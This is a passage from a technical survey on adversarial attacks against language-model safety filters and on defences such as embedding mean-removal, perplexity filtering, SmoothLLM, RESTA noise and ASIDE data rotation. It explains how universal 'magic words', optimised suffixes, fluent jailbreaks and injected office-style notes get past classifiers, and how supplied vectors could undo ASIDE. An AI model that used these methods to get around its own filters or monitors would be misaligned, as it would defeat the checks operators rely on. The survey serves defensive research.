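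If embeddings pointed equally in all directions, their average over many texts would be close to zero. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, measured this average in 38 encoders and found that its length ranged from 0.19 to 0.86. Nearly all of these encoders seem to produce vectors of length 1, so most texts share a large component in one direction. This direction seems to depend more on the encoder than on the language, because in one model the average for English and the average for ten languages were only 13 degrees apart.

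Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, turned this into an attack. They looked for words that move any text's embedding further along the common direction when added to the end of the text, sometimes repeated up to 16 times. On the encoder sentence-t5-base, two unrelated texts have an average similarity of 0.71, and a single added word raised that to 0.79, an increase of two and a half standard deviations. A classifier trained on ordinary texts has hardly any training examples that far along the common direction, so it is unreliable there.

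Testing all 32,100 tokens of the vocabulary took 16 hours on one graphics processor. Embedding each token alone and then testing only those closest to the common direction found equally good words in 13 seconds. Liang and colleagues also used the gradient to calculate an ideal token embedding, then tested the real tokens nearest to it. This form of projection worked, perhaps because they tried many candidates instead of only the nearest. They also suggest, but did not test, that some rare tokens may still lie close to the ideal vector by chance because they change little during training.

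They measured the damage with the AUC, the probability that a filter gives a random harmful text a higher harm score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for three kinds of classifier on a larger encoder, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, attacked with one word found by the search on sentence-t5-base.

| Classifier | Prompts, clean | Prompts, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
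|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Small neural network | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Support vector machine | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.27 |

An AUC well below 0.5 means the filter tends to score harmful texts as safer than harmless ones, which is worse than guessing. Filters built on two other large encoders held up better. Their AUCs started at 0.94 to 0.97, and the most damaging words lowered them to 0.63 and 0.67.

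A user can attack the filter on answers by asking the chatbot to add the word to its reply. Liang and colleagues show a dozen conversations with commercial chatbots in which a request failed without the extra word and succeeded with it. These conversations are weak evidence, because nobody outside the companies knows whether the chatbots used such a filter, and a second attempt can succeed by luck.

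### Removing the common direction

Liang and colleagues propose a simple repair. The operator estimates the average embedding $\bar{e}$ from a large sample of texts, subtracts it from every embedding $e$ and scales the result back to length 1:

$$e' = \frac{e - \bar{e}}{\|e - \bar{e}\|_2}.$$

The published similarities for sentence-t5-base show roughly why this helps. The average similarity between unit vectors is the square of the length of their average, so an average similarity of 0.71 implies that $\bar{e}$ has length 0.84. The following table splits a typical embedding into a part along the common direction and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contains nearly everything that distinguishes one text from another. The table assumes that the added word changes the sizes of the two parts but not the direction of the perpendicular part.

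| | Along the common direction | At right angles to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Text with the added word | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary text, repaired | 0 | 1 |
| Text with the added word, repaired | 0.26 | 0.96 |

Because the length is fixed at 1, pushing a vector along the common direction shrinks the informative part, here by about a third. Subtracting the average removes most of the component along the common direction, and rescaling then restores the informative part almost to full size. Ren and colleagues prefer a variant that removes this component entirely, which would completely undo the attack in this simplified picture.

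The rescaling has to treat all directions alike. Standardisation, a common alternative, divides each dimension by its usual spread, but Liang and colleagues found that it gave little protection and sometimes lowered the AUC. Ordinary embeddings vary very little along the common direction, and the researchers suggest that dividing by that small spread magnifies the attacker's shift along it.

A text filter cannot remove the common component, because every text has it, including texts that nobody has tampered with, and no particular characters carry it. The operator could block the words used in attacks, and Liang and colleagues recommend removing odd tokens from the vocabulary. But some of the effective words are ordinary English, and a search for new ones takes only seconds. Subtracting one vector from the embeddings weakens all the words that rely on the common component, including those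 that nobody has found yet.

The repair removes one large shared weakness, but no adaptive test has shown what remains, so the evidence for it is weaker than the reasoning. On sentence-t5-base, it recovered much or all of the AUC lost to two words, one that pushed texts along the common direction and one that moved them away from texts with the same meaning. Liang and colleagues had found both words by attacking the unrepaired encoder, and they report no new search against the repaired one. An attacker who knew about the repair would look for words that move the embedding at right angles to the common direction, where the subtraction changes nothing.

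In Ren and colleagues' tests on five encoders, their variant had little effect on ordinary tasks, changing average scores by between −0.05 and +0.69 percentage points. They didn't test it against attacks.

The common direction may also matter in search. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that, among encoders that use cosine similarity, those with more tightly clustered embeddings tended to be easier to attack. E5 was more vulnerable than MiniLM, and Ren and colleagues found that the average embedding had a length of 0.83 to 0.86 for four E5 models but only 0.19 for a MiniLM model. This is only a correlation, and spreading out the embeddings clearly isn't enough to prevent attacks, because GASLITE reached first place for every query on MiniLM too.

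### Misspelled captions and CLIP

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Image search can therefore compare a typed query directly with stored pictures, and the image generator Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret its prompts. Changing one or two well-chosen characters can move the text embedding a long way, even when a person can read past the typing error.

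Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, fine-tuned the text encoder to resist such changes. Their method, LEAF, keeps a frozen copy $f_0$ of the original encoder and trains the new one, $f_\theta$, to give a misspelled caption $S_i'$ the vector that the original gave the correct caption $S_i$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{S_i'} \big\| f_0(S_i) - f_\theta(S_i') \big\|_2^2.$$

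The maximum means training uses the most damaging misspelling it can find. To find one quickly, LEAF tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the position with the largest error, then tries 50 random characters there. This gave almost the same robustness as a more thorough search called Charmer, and took 3.2 seconds per batch instead of 118. Because the new vectors stay close to the old ones, the image generator doesn't need retraining.

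LEAF's training alters only the input text but measures how far the embedding moves as a result. It needs no perturbation radius, because every displaced embedding comes from a misspelling that somebody could type.

Training an encoder to ignore misspellings requires choosing which ones should leave the meaning unchanged. One changed letter turns "cat" into "car", and an encoder trained to ignore that change would confuse the two. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore excluded changes that create a new English word. Without this rule, accuracy at recognising ordinary images fell from 74.7 to 65.5 per cent.

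They tested the fine-tuned encoder by running Charmer, a stronger attack than the one used in training, directly against it. When Charmer could change one character, LEAF raised accuracy at sorting news articles by subject from 44.5 per cent to about 63 per cent, and accuracy on clean text changed little. For image search, the attacker changed characters in each query to move its embedding towards that of an unrelated text. The table shows how often the right picture came first. The LEAF rows also use an image encoder trained to resist attacks.

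| Encoder | Unchanged query (%) | Two characters changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 49.1 | 30.7 |
| The same with LEAF | 48.7 | 40.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 60.6 | 37.5 |
| The same with LEAF | 56.0 | 48.7 |

The improvement is partial, and the larger model loses over four points when nobody is attacking. Image generation showed a similar pattern. Given five sample captions with two characters changed in each, a version of Stable Diffusion drew something completely different from the original picture for two of them. With LEAF, all five pictures resembled the originals, though one had the wrong number of objects.

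LEAF's protection extended beyond the single-character changes used in training. The ordinary encoder's accuracy on news articles was close to zero once the attacker could change four characters, and LEAF was more accurate at every number of changes up to five. Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't test changes to whole words, which often alter the meaning, or attacks that change the text and the image together.

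The fine-tuned encoders also made it easier to recover a text from its vector. On the smaller model, a gradient search recovered 46.4 per cent of a caption's words, up from 34.4 per cent before fine-tuning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider this a benefit because it makes the encoder easier to interpret. It would be a drawback for a company that stores embeddings of private documents, because someone who stole the embeddings could recover more of the text.

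### Disguised prompts close to clean ones

A detector can also classify texts accurately while some of the vectors it depends on are misplaced. In *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, Mashaido and Das (2026) trained three small encoders to detect prompts with hidden instructions. Some of the prompts were disguised with lookalike letters, invisible characters, emoji and stray punctuation. The detectors sorted prompts into four classes, including one for clean prompts and one for disguised prompts, with 99.3 or 99.4 per cent accuracy.

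The researchers then measured distances between the final embeddings in one of the detectors. On average, two clean prompts were 1.71 apart, while a clean and a disguised prompt were 24.34 apart. But the closest clean and disguised prompts were 1.02 apart, less than the average distance between two clean ones. Mashaido and Das call this "latent embedding collapse" and conclude that high accuracy can hide a fragile representation.

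The closest pair is an extreme case, so it doesn't show how common the overlap is. The published averages and spreads are consistent with about 4 per cent of the disguised prompts lying among the clean ones and the rest lying far away. If the four classes were equally large in the test and all the detector's errors fell on disguised prompts, it would misclassify about 2.8 per cent of them. Many of the overlapping prompts may therefore be ones it misclassifies, although Mashaido and Das say the overlap occurs despite correct predictions. They generated the clean prompts from templates and applied the disguises at random, so a few disguised prompts may have changed very little.

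The disguises in this experiment were chosen at random, not to defeat the detector. An attacker could try disguises until one produced an embedding among the clean ones, and then keep using it. Accuracy on random disguises is therefore a poor guide to how well the detector would work against an attacker.

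## Defences that act on the text

An operator can defend a chatbot by checking or changing each prompt before the model receives it. This doesn't require access to the model's weights or embedding vectors, so it works even for a model the operator can reach only through an API. Researchers designed many of these defences in 2023 to stop GCG, the text attack that appends optimised gibberish to a request. The defences work well against that gibberish but are much less reliable against fluent text and against attackers who know about them.

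### Rejecting improbable text

A perplexity filter runs the prompt through a language model, which can be a small one separate from the chatbot, and measures how predictable the text is. For tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the perplexity is

$$\operatorname{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity filter rejects prompts whose perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, exceeds a threshold. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The filter relies on the assumption that attacks have higher perplexity than honest prompts, but typing errors can also raise perplexity. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the perplexity under GPT-2 rises from 137 for "This film is good" to 1,045 for "This film is goodd".

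Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold of their perplexity filter at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench. On five small chatbots, the filter caught nearly every GCG prompt, but it also rejected about 6 per cent of ordinary instructions. According to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), Alon and Kamfonas also had trouble with false alarms and trained a classifier to make the final decision.

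A long prompt can also hide a short suffix. If 80 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 50 come before 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 10,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 144. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches separately. With windows of ten tokens, Jain and colleagues caught every GCG prompt and rejected about 9 per cent of ordinary ones.

Jain and colleagues then attacked the filter by adding perplexity to the loss, so that the search looked for suffixes that were both effective and predictable. GCG struggled to find them. With 20-token suffixes, 32 per cent of the attacks succeeded against the chatbot and 17 per cent passed the windowed filter. With ten-token suffixes, the figures were 52 and 32 per cent. They attributed the filter's resilience to the weakness of text optimisers, and warned that better ones might appear.

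Attackers can get past a perplexity filter by writing readable text, without needing a better optimiser. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of Google's models, reports that perplexity filtering worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text.

### Paraphrasing and retokenising

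The operator can have another language model paraphrase a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it. This defence assumes that the paraphrase will keep an honest request intact but lose the exact tokens that an attack depends on. Jain and colleagues tested it using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the prompts. The table shows how often each chatbot gave a harmful answer.

| Model | GCG prompt (%) | GCG prompt, paraphrased (%) | Plain harmful request (%) |
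|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco 7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca 7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect but kept the harmful request, so the outcome depended on whether the chatbot would refuse that request without the suffix. Alpaca usually did not refuse. Paraphrasing ordinary instructions also lowered the quality of the answers by roughly 10 to 15 per cent.

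An attacker can also target the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues found a prompt that made Llama 2, acting as the paraphraser, output a chosen ten-token attack string exactly. They needed the model's weights to find this prompt, and an attacker without them would find it harder.

Retokenising is a milder change, because it only alters how the text is divided into tokens. Many tokenizers start from single characters and repeatedly merge common pairs. If the tokenizer skips some merges at random, "studying" may become "study" and "ing", and the model looks up different rows of its embedding matrix. Skipping 40 per cent of the merges lowered GCG's success rate from 79 to 52 per cent on Vicuna, but didn't lower it on Falcon. It also raised the success rate of plain harmful requests on Vicuna from 6 to 11 per cent. Jain and colleagues suggest that refusal training works less well on text with unusual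 tokens.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that GCG suffixes are brittle. Changing a tenth of the characters usually stops the suffix from working, but a person or a language model can often still understand the request that precedes it.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, commonly ten, and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, such as 10 per cent. It can replace scattered characters, replace one continuous stretch or insert extra characters. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, so the defence doesn't need to know where the adversarial suffix is. The chatbot answers every copy, and a judge program marks each answer as harmful or not. SmoothLLM then picks an answer at random from those that match the majority verdict.

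Suppose each copy has a probability $q$ of producing a harmful answer. The attack gets through if more than half of the $N$ copies do so, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{h > N/2} \binom{N}{h}\, q^h (1-q)^{N-h},$$

where $h$ is the number of harmful answers.

If $q$ is 0.2, the attack succeeds 20 per cent of the time against a single copy, but only 0.6 per cent against a vote among ten. When most copies still produce a harmful answer, voting makes the attack more likely to succeed. If $q$ is 0.7, the success rate rises from 70 to 85 per cent.

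In the original experiments, GCG succeeded 98 per cent of the time on Vicuna and 51 per cent on Llama 2. SmoothLLM brought both rates below 1 per cent when it used more than six copies of the prompt and scattered character replacements. With two copies and 10 per cent of the characters changed, the rates were 13.9 per cent on Vicuna and 3.1 per cent on Llama 2. The defence also needed far fewer queries than the attack, since GCG used about 256,000 to find one suffix.

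Robey and colleagues also tested PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes readable prompts and revises them when they fail. The table compares their defence with a perplexity filter.

| Attack and model | No defence (%) | Perplexity filter (%) | SmoothLLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on Vicuna | 58 | 1 | 1 |
| PAIR on Vicuna | 82 | 81 | 47 |
| PAIR on GPT-3.5 | 76 | 15 | 12 |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 50 | 43 | 25 |

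The two defences did equally well against gibberish. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, but about half of PAIR's successful attacks on Vicuna and GPT-4 still got past it.

SmoothLLM also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of its suffix have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that success falls off gradually instead. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, they fitted the curve

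$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\, e^{-0.376k} + 0.013.$$

On this curve, about 4 per cent of attacks still work after six changes, and the rate never drops below 1.3 per cent. The revised guarantee accounts for these surviving attacks, but it uses a survival rate measured on attacks that nobody had designed to withstand the changes. It therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who looks for a more robust suffix.

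### How a changed character damages the prompt

Changing 10 per cent of the characters gives a five-letter word a 41 per cent chance of containing at least one error. A misspelled word often splits into different tokens, so one changed character can replace a word's vector with several unrelated ones and shift every later token to a new position. The next section covers a defence that avoids these abrupt changes by adding a little noise to the vectors.

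SmoothLLM's changes to the prompt can make a model's answers worse. When it made 20 copies of each prompt and replaced one continuous stretch of 5 per cent of the characters in each copy, Vicuna's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4 to 71.9 per cent. At 20 per cent, one prompt became so garbled that Llama 2 replied that it made no sense. The judge program counted this reply as a successful attack because it contained none of the usual refusal phrases, so some of SmoothLLM's apparent failures at high replacement rates are scoring errors.

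### Changing the words but keeping the meaning

Semantic smoothing keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces the random character changes with rewrites meant to preserve the meaning. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses seven kinds of rewrite, including correcting spelling, summarising and translating into French. A small trained network selects among them for each prompt. It tends to select light corrections for harmless prompts and summaries for attacks, since a summary may drop the fictional story around a harmful request.

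The table gives their results on Vicuna 13B for 50 harmful requests. The AutoDAN attack evolves readable prompts from handwritten ones. "Reused" means that the prompts had already worked on the undefended model, and "direct" means that the attack ran against the defended system. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers over an older model's on ordinary requests.

| Defence | GCG, reused (%) | PAIR, reused (%) | PAIR, direct (%) | AutoDAN, reused (%) | AutoDAN, direct (%) | Answers preferred (%) |
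|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 76 | 100 | 90 | 86.9 |
| Paraphrasing | 20 | 36 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 72.2 |
| SmoothLLM, scattered replacements | 0 | 46 | 48 | 56 | 56 | 58.7 |
| Semantic smoothing | 2 | 20 | 34 | 26 | 42 | 84.4 |

Semantic smoothing preserved nearly all of the answer quality, whereas SmoothLLM reduced it a great deal. The network used in semantic smoothing was trained on other GCG and PAIR prompts, which probably helped against those two attacks, but the defence also did best against AutoDAN, which was not in its training data. Paraphrasing seemed to work reasonably well until PAIR was aimed directly at it, which nearly doubled the attack's success rate.

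Ji and colleagues also found that rewriting can preserve an attack. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, it dropped the suffix in 17 and turned it into a readable instruction in the other 83, such as a request to answer in the form of a poem or a piece of code. The answers to the original prompts often reflected these instructions. People who were shown an answer and two paraphrased prompts picked the right prompt 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. So at least some of the gibberish has meaning for the model, and a faithful rewrite may keep that meaning.

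### Attackers who plan for the defence

GCG is hard to run directly against SmoothLLM because the random changes and the vote have no usable gradient. An attacker might average the gradients over several altered copies, but changing characters also changes the number of tokens, so the gradients have different sizes. Robey and colleagues therefore optimised suffixes against a stand-in that changed tokens instead of characters. These suffixes did no better against SmoothLLM than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the suffixes were optimised against token changes rather than the character changes SmoothLLM makes.

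An attacker doesn't need gradients. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences with methods that included having a language model propose a text, scoring the result and asking the model for a better one. Their success rate exceeded 90 per cent against most of the defences, although most of the 12 had near-zero rates in their original evaluations. The study didn't test SmoothLLM, but the same kind of search could be run against it, with extra queries to average out the randomness.

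The study included four classifiers that read text and block whatever looks like an attack. Three are small language models trained on examples of harmless and malicious text, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The researchers tested them on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material a model reads while working for somebody else. The search succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71 per cent of the time against PIGuard.

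Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, such as a supposed company policy that required deleting a file. Nothing marks such a note as malicious out of context, and a classifier strict enough to block it would also block many real ones. The automated search had the advantage of receiving the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which outsiders may not get. But Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants, who together broke every scenario on a selection of the defences, while the automated search broke 69 per cent.

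Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one layer of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop careless attackers, but stacking several did not prevent the researchers' own attacks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports that a layered defence cut attack success from 90 per cent to between 15 and 25 per cent. That is a useful reduction, but an attacker who can keep trying still has a good chance of succeeding.

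### Fluent jailbreaks on newer models

Fluent text can get past these defences even when attackers don't adapt it to them. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly role-plays and invented scenarios from public websites, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without a defence, four models refused every prompt, while Phi-4 complied with 24 per cent and Granite 4.1 with 56 per cent.

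The defences hardly changed the average, which was 13.3 per cent without a defence, 15.2 per cent with SmoothLLM, 16.0 per cent with semantic smoothing and 11.5 per cent with a perplexity filter. Swapping a few letters doesn't change the request in a role-play prompt, and a good paraphrase preserves it. The model's training mattered far more than the defence.

Pratap and colleagues also argue that SmoothLLM can do harm, because Phi-4's attack success rate rose from 24 to 38 per cent with it. Voting can raise the rate when most copies of a prompt succeed, as the calculation above showed. But the rate fell to 11 per cent with their perplexity filter, which flagged no prompts. The filter can't have caused that drop, so differences of this size may come from chance or inconsistent judging.

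### Vectors that never pass through the text

The tests on doctored models showed that defences acting on the text can't undo a change made after the embedding lookup. If a server accepts the whole prompt as vectors, a perplexity filter has no text to score and SmoothLLM has no characters to change.

When an attack appends vectors to an ordinary harmful request, a defence can still inspect the text of the request. The perplexity filter of Jain and colleagues would let the AdvBench requests through, because they set its threshold from the perplexities of those requests. Paraphrasing would reword the request but leave the appended vectors unchanged. A classifier has a better chance, since the request is undisguised and its wording may be enough to block it. If the attacker sends the request itself as vectors, the classifier no longer has that wording to inspect, and only a defence at or after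 the embedding lookup can interfere.

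## Defences that change the vectors while the model runs

An operator who runs the model can also apply a defence after the embedding lookup, where it can act on attacks that arrive as either text or vectors. Some defences add random noise to disrupt finely tuned attacks. Others use vectors to mark text from outsiders, and one removes the direction that the vectors of a text share most strongly. Researchers have tested some of these defences only against ready-made attacks. Where they have tried attacks that take the defence into account, those attacks usually do better.

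### Noise and a vote on each token

The defence of Hase and colleagues, called RESTA, makes $k$ copies of the prompt's token embeddings and adds fresh random noise to each copy. It changes only the user's part of the prompt, because a user can't alter the operator's instructions or the markers between speakers. The model predicts the next token from every noisy copy $\tilde{e}^{(i)}$, and the most common prediction becomes the next token of the answer:

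$$y_t = \operatorname{mode}_{\,i=1,\ldots,k}\; \arg\max_{v}\, f\big(\tilde{e}^{(i)}, E(y_1), \ldots, E(y_{t-1})\big)_v .$$

RESTA appends the ordinary embedding of the winning token to every copy and repeats the vote. After the first $l$ tokens, it drops the noisy copies, and the model completes the answer from the original prompt and the tokens chosen so far. With $k = 10$ and $l = 20$, the values used in the tests, an answer of 500 tokens takes 680 predictions. SmoothLLM would need 5,000 predictions to generate ten complete answers, and it also needs a judge program.

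Hase and colleagues tried four kinds of noise. In the table, $z$ is a vector of independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, $z_1$ is a single such draw, $u = e/\|e\|_2$ is the direction of the embedding $e$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

| Noise | New vector | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | $e + z$ | Every direction equally |
| Hard directional | $e + z_1 u$ | Only the length, or the sign if $z_1$ is very negative |
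| Soft directional | $e + z \odot u$ | Mostly the entries that were already large |
| Orthogonal | $e + z - (u \cdot z)\,u$ | Everything except the part along $e$ |

Isotropic noise reduced GCG's success on Vicuna 13B from nearly its full rate to zero as $\sigma$ rose from 0.01 to 0.04. Soft directional noise needed a $\sigma$ of 0.5 to 2.5, but the two kinds of noise were similar in length. Vicuna 13B's embeddings have 5,120 dimensions, so the isotropic noise had a length of about 0.7 to 2.9, while the typical length of soft directional noise is $\sigma$ itself.

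The next table compares the defences on Vicuna 13B, with RESTA using hard directional noise. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4o prefers the model's answers over a fixed set of reference answers. IFEval measures how often the model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word count. A dash means the published summary gives no figure.

| Defence | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | IFEval (%) |
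|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 84.1 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 7 | 65.8 | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| RESTA, $\sigma = 0.4$ | – | 50.0 | 60.5 | 44.4 |
| RESTA, $\sigma = 0.8$ | 9 | – | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| RESTA, $\sigma = 1.0$ | 2 | 30.4 | 50.3 | 27.5 |
| RESTA's vote with character noise (8%) | 44 | – | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| RESTA's vote with character noise (6%) | – | 63.4 | 46.1 | 32.3 |

At $\sigma = 0.8$, RESTA stopped GCG about as well as SmoothLLM and kept far more of the answer quality. Part of that advantage comes from the procedure, since SmoothLLM returns an answer to a damaged prompt and RESTA completes its answer from the clean one. But the versions with character noise also used RESTA's procedure, and they defended less well against both attacks and scored lower on AlpacaEval, so the noise on the vectors also helps. On IFEval, RESTA lost a third of its score at $\sigma = 0.8$, which left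 it level with character noise.

### Why noise on vectors costs less meaning

Isotropic noise can move a vector as far as a changed letter does, but it spreads the movement over thousands of directions. If the nearest other token is 1.0 away, the noise has to move the vector more than 0.5 toward it before that token becomes closer. With $\sigma = 0.02$, that is 25 standard deviations, so in practice the noisy vector stays closest to its own token.

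Hard directional noise probably also does little harm because Llama models, including Vicuna, rescale each vector to a standard length before attention, so lengthening an embedding mainly changes its weight relative to what later layers add. Hase and colleagues expected an embedding's direction to carry its meaning, and hard noise did give the best trade-off against PAIR. But soft noise did best against a third attack, which combines a handwritten template with a random search, lowering the attack's success rate from 96 to 44 per cent.

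These results are somewhat optimistic because they use a setting chosen for each attack, while an operator has to pick one kind of noise before knowing which attack will come. Operators also need noise least against GCG, since a perplexity filter in the same study caught every GCG prompt and rejected under 1 per cent of ordinary ones.

### When a vote can change the outcome

In the toy model from earlier, which refuses whenever $2x - y$ is above 0, the vote would not stop the attack. The attack point (0, 1.2) scores −1.2, and because the noise is symmetric and the boundary is straight, each noisy copy is more likely than not to stay on the answering side. Voting helps only if the attack lies in a small region where the model complies, surrounded by points where it refuses. GCG suffixes seem to lie in such regions. PAIR's readable prompts evidently do so less often, since a third of them still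 worked under even the strongest noise in the table.

Noise can also turn a refusal into a harmful answer. In Dubey and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers after 1.8 noisy attempts on average, which implies that more than half of the noisy copies complied. A vote among such copies would turn many refusals into harmful answers. Dubey and colleagues tuned their noise to produce harmful answers, so RESTA's noise may be safer, but Hase and colleagues tested RESTA only on jailbreak prompts, not on plain harmful requests.

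Those jailbreak prompts came from a public collection and had been optimised against undefended models. Nobody has published an attack aimed at RESTA, but there are good reasons to think one would work. Unlike SmoothLLM's character changes, noise on the vectors doesn't change the number of tokens, so an attacker could average the gradients from many noisy copies and look for a suffix that works despite the noise. The vote also stops after 20 tokens, so it doesn't protect against replies that turn harmful later.

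An attacker who supplies vectors is in an even stronger position. RESTA would add noise to those vectors too, which no text defence can do, but the attacker could send vectors so long that noise of a fixed size barely changes their direction. The closest thing to a test is the vector that kept a reasoning model from finishing. The search for that vector converged under isotropic noise with $\sigma = 0.2$, five times the strongest isotropic noise that RESTA needed against GCG, though the model and the attack's aim were different.

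### Marking data with a rotation

Operators have an advantage against prompt injection that they lack against jailbreaks, because their software can track where text came from. An email program can distinguish the words its user typed from those in somebody else's message, and it only has to pass that information to the model. Programs usually do this by putting delimiters around the message, but a delimiter consists of tokens, and an outsider may be able to type the same ones. The outsider may not even need to, because according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), when a text's style conflicts with its tags, style affects the hidden states more, and an injected text inherits the authority of whatever role it imitates.

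Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, put the information into the vectors instead. Instructions keep their normal token embeddings. For every token that the operator's software labels as data, ASIDE takes the numbers in the embedding two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

$$R(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \ldots) = (-x_2,\, x_1,\, -x_4,\, x_3,\, \ldots).$$

The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it. In the toy model, token A would move from (1.0, 0.2) to (−0.2, 1.0), and its score would change from 1.8 to −1.4. A model that has not been trained on rotated vectors would therefore process them incorrectly, so ASIDE requires fine-tuning.

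Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 51,800 ordinary instructions and answers, without any examples of attacks. For comparison, they gave the same training to standard models, with special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which. They also trained models with ISE, an older method that adds one learned vector to the embedding of every data token.

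The table shows injection success rates averaged over the six models. The ISE column averages the published results for the individual models. BIPIA hides instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code. StruQ's injections are meant to make the model print a particular word. They come after the data (in-distribution) or both before and after it (out-of-distribution).

| Test | Standard model (%) | ISE (%) | ASIDE (%) |
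|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7 | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3 | 14.6 | 8.8 |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6 | 46.2 | 28.1 |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45.0 | 50.8 | 36.0 |

The improvement on BIPIA's texts is solid, because all six models improved. On StruQ, most of the improvement comes from Qwen3, where in-distribution attack success fell from 47.0 to 8.1 per cent, and Mistral, where it fell from 33.4 to 9.6 per cent. On Llama 3.1 it fell only from 43.3 to 41.3 per cent. The standard Qwen3 model's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 points across its three runs.

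Mistral's gain may come from the ASIDE version following fewer instructions of any kind, including injected ones. In another test, which placed an extra instruction in the trusted part of the prompt, where the model should follow it, the standard Mistral model did so 45.0 per cent of the time and the ASIDE version 25.3 per cent. However, the two versions scored about the same on AlpacaEval.

### Why a rotation lasts longer than an offset

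Both ISE and ASIDE mark every data token before the first layer, and at that point a simple classifier can perfectly separate data from instructions with either method. In later layers of Llama 3.1, the classifier's accuracy with ISE dropped to roughly that of the standard model, while its accuracy with ASIDE stayed higher throughout. Zverev and colleagues also tried eight rotation angles on Qwen3, from 22.5 to 180 degrees, and 90 degrees separated data from instructions best.

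Part of the explanation may be that an added vector can be too small to matter next to a large hidden state, whereas a rotation changes a long vector as thoroughly as a short one. Kariyappa and Suh (2025) ran into this problem in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*. Qwen2.5's hidden states are much larger than Llama's, and they had to start training with added vectors five times as large before the defence worked well on it.

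An attacker cannot avoid the rotation by choosing different text, because the software rotates the embedding of every token in the data. A typed token could pass for an instruction only if its rotated embedding happened to lie near the ordinary embedding of another token, which is very unlikely in thousands of dimensions.

An attacker who can supply vectors directly can easily undo the rotation. Applying $R$ twice negates a vector, so the attacker can send $-Re$, which the server's rotation turns into the instruction vector $e$. If the server doesn't rotate vectors supplied from outside, the attacker can send $e$ itself. An experiment by Zverev and colleagues shows how much this would help the attacker. They took 1,000 prompts with injected instructions and removed the rotation from only the injected tokens. The ASIDE model then followed nearly twice as many of the injections.

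### Attacks that take the mark into account

ASIDE's published tests use fixed injections, written without regard to the defence. Its rotation keeps an outsider from disguising data as instructions, but an outsider could still search for words that make the model obey an instruction marked as data. The closest evidence comes from Kariyappa and Suh, who ran GCG with full access to the weights against delimiters, ISE and their own method, AIR. AIR adds a learned vector for the token's role in every layer, so that the mark can't fade. If $x_{ij}$ is the vector for token $i$ at layer $j$, and $k_i$ is that token's role, then

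$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + s_j^{(k_i)} .$$

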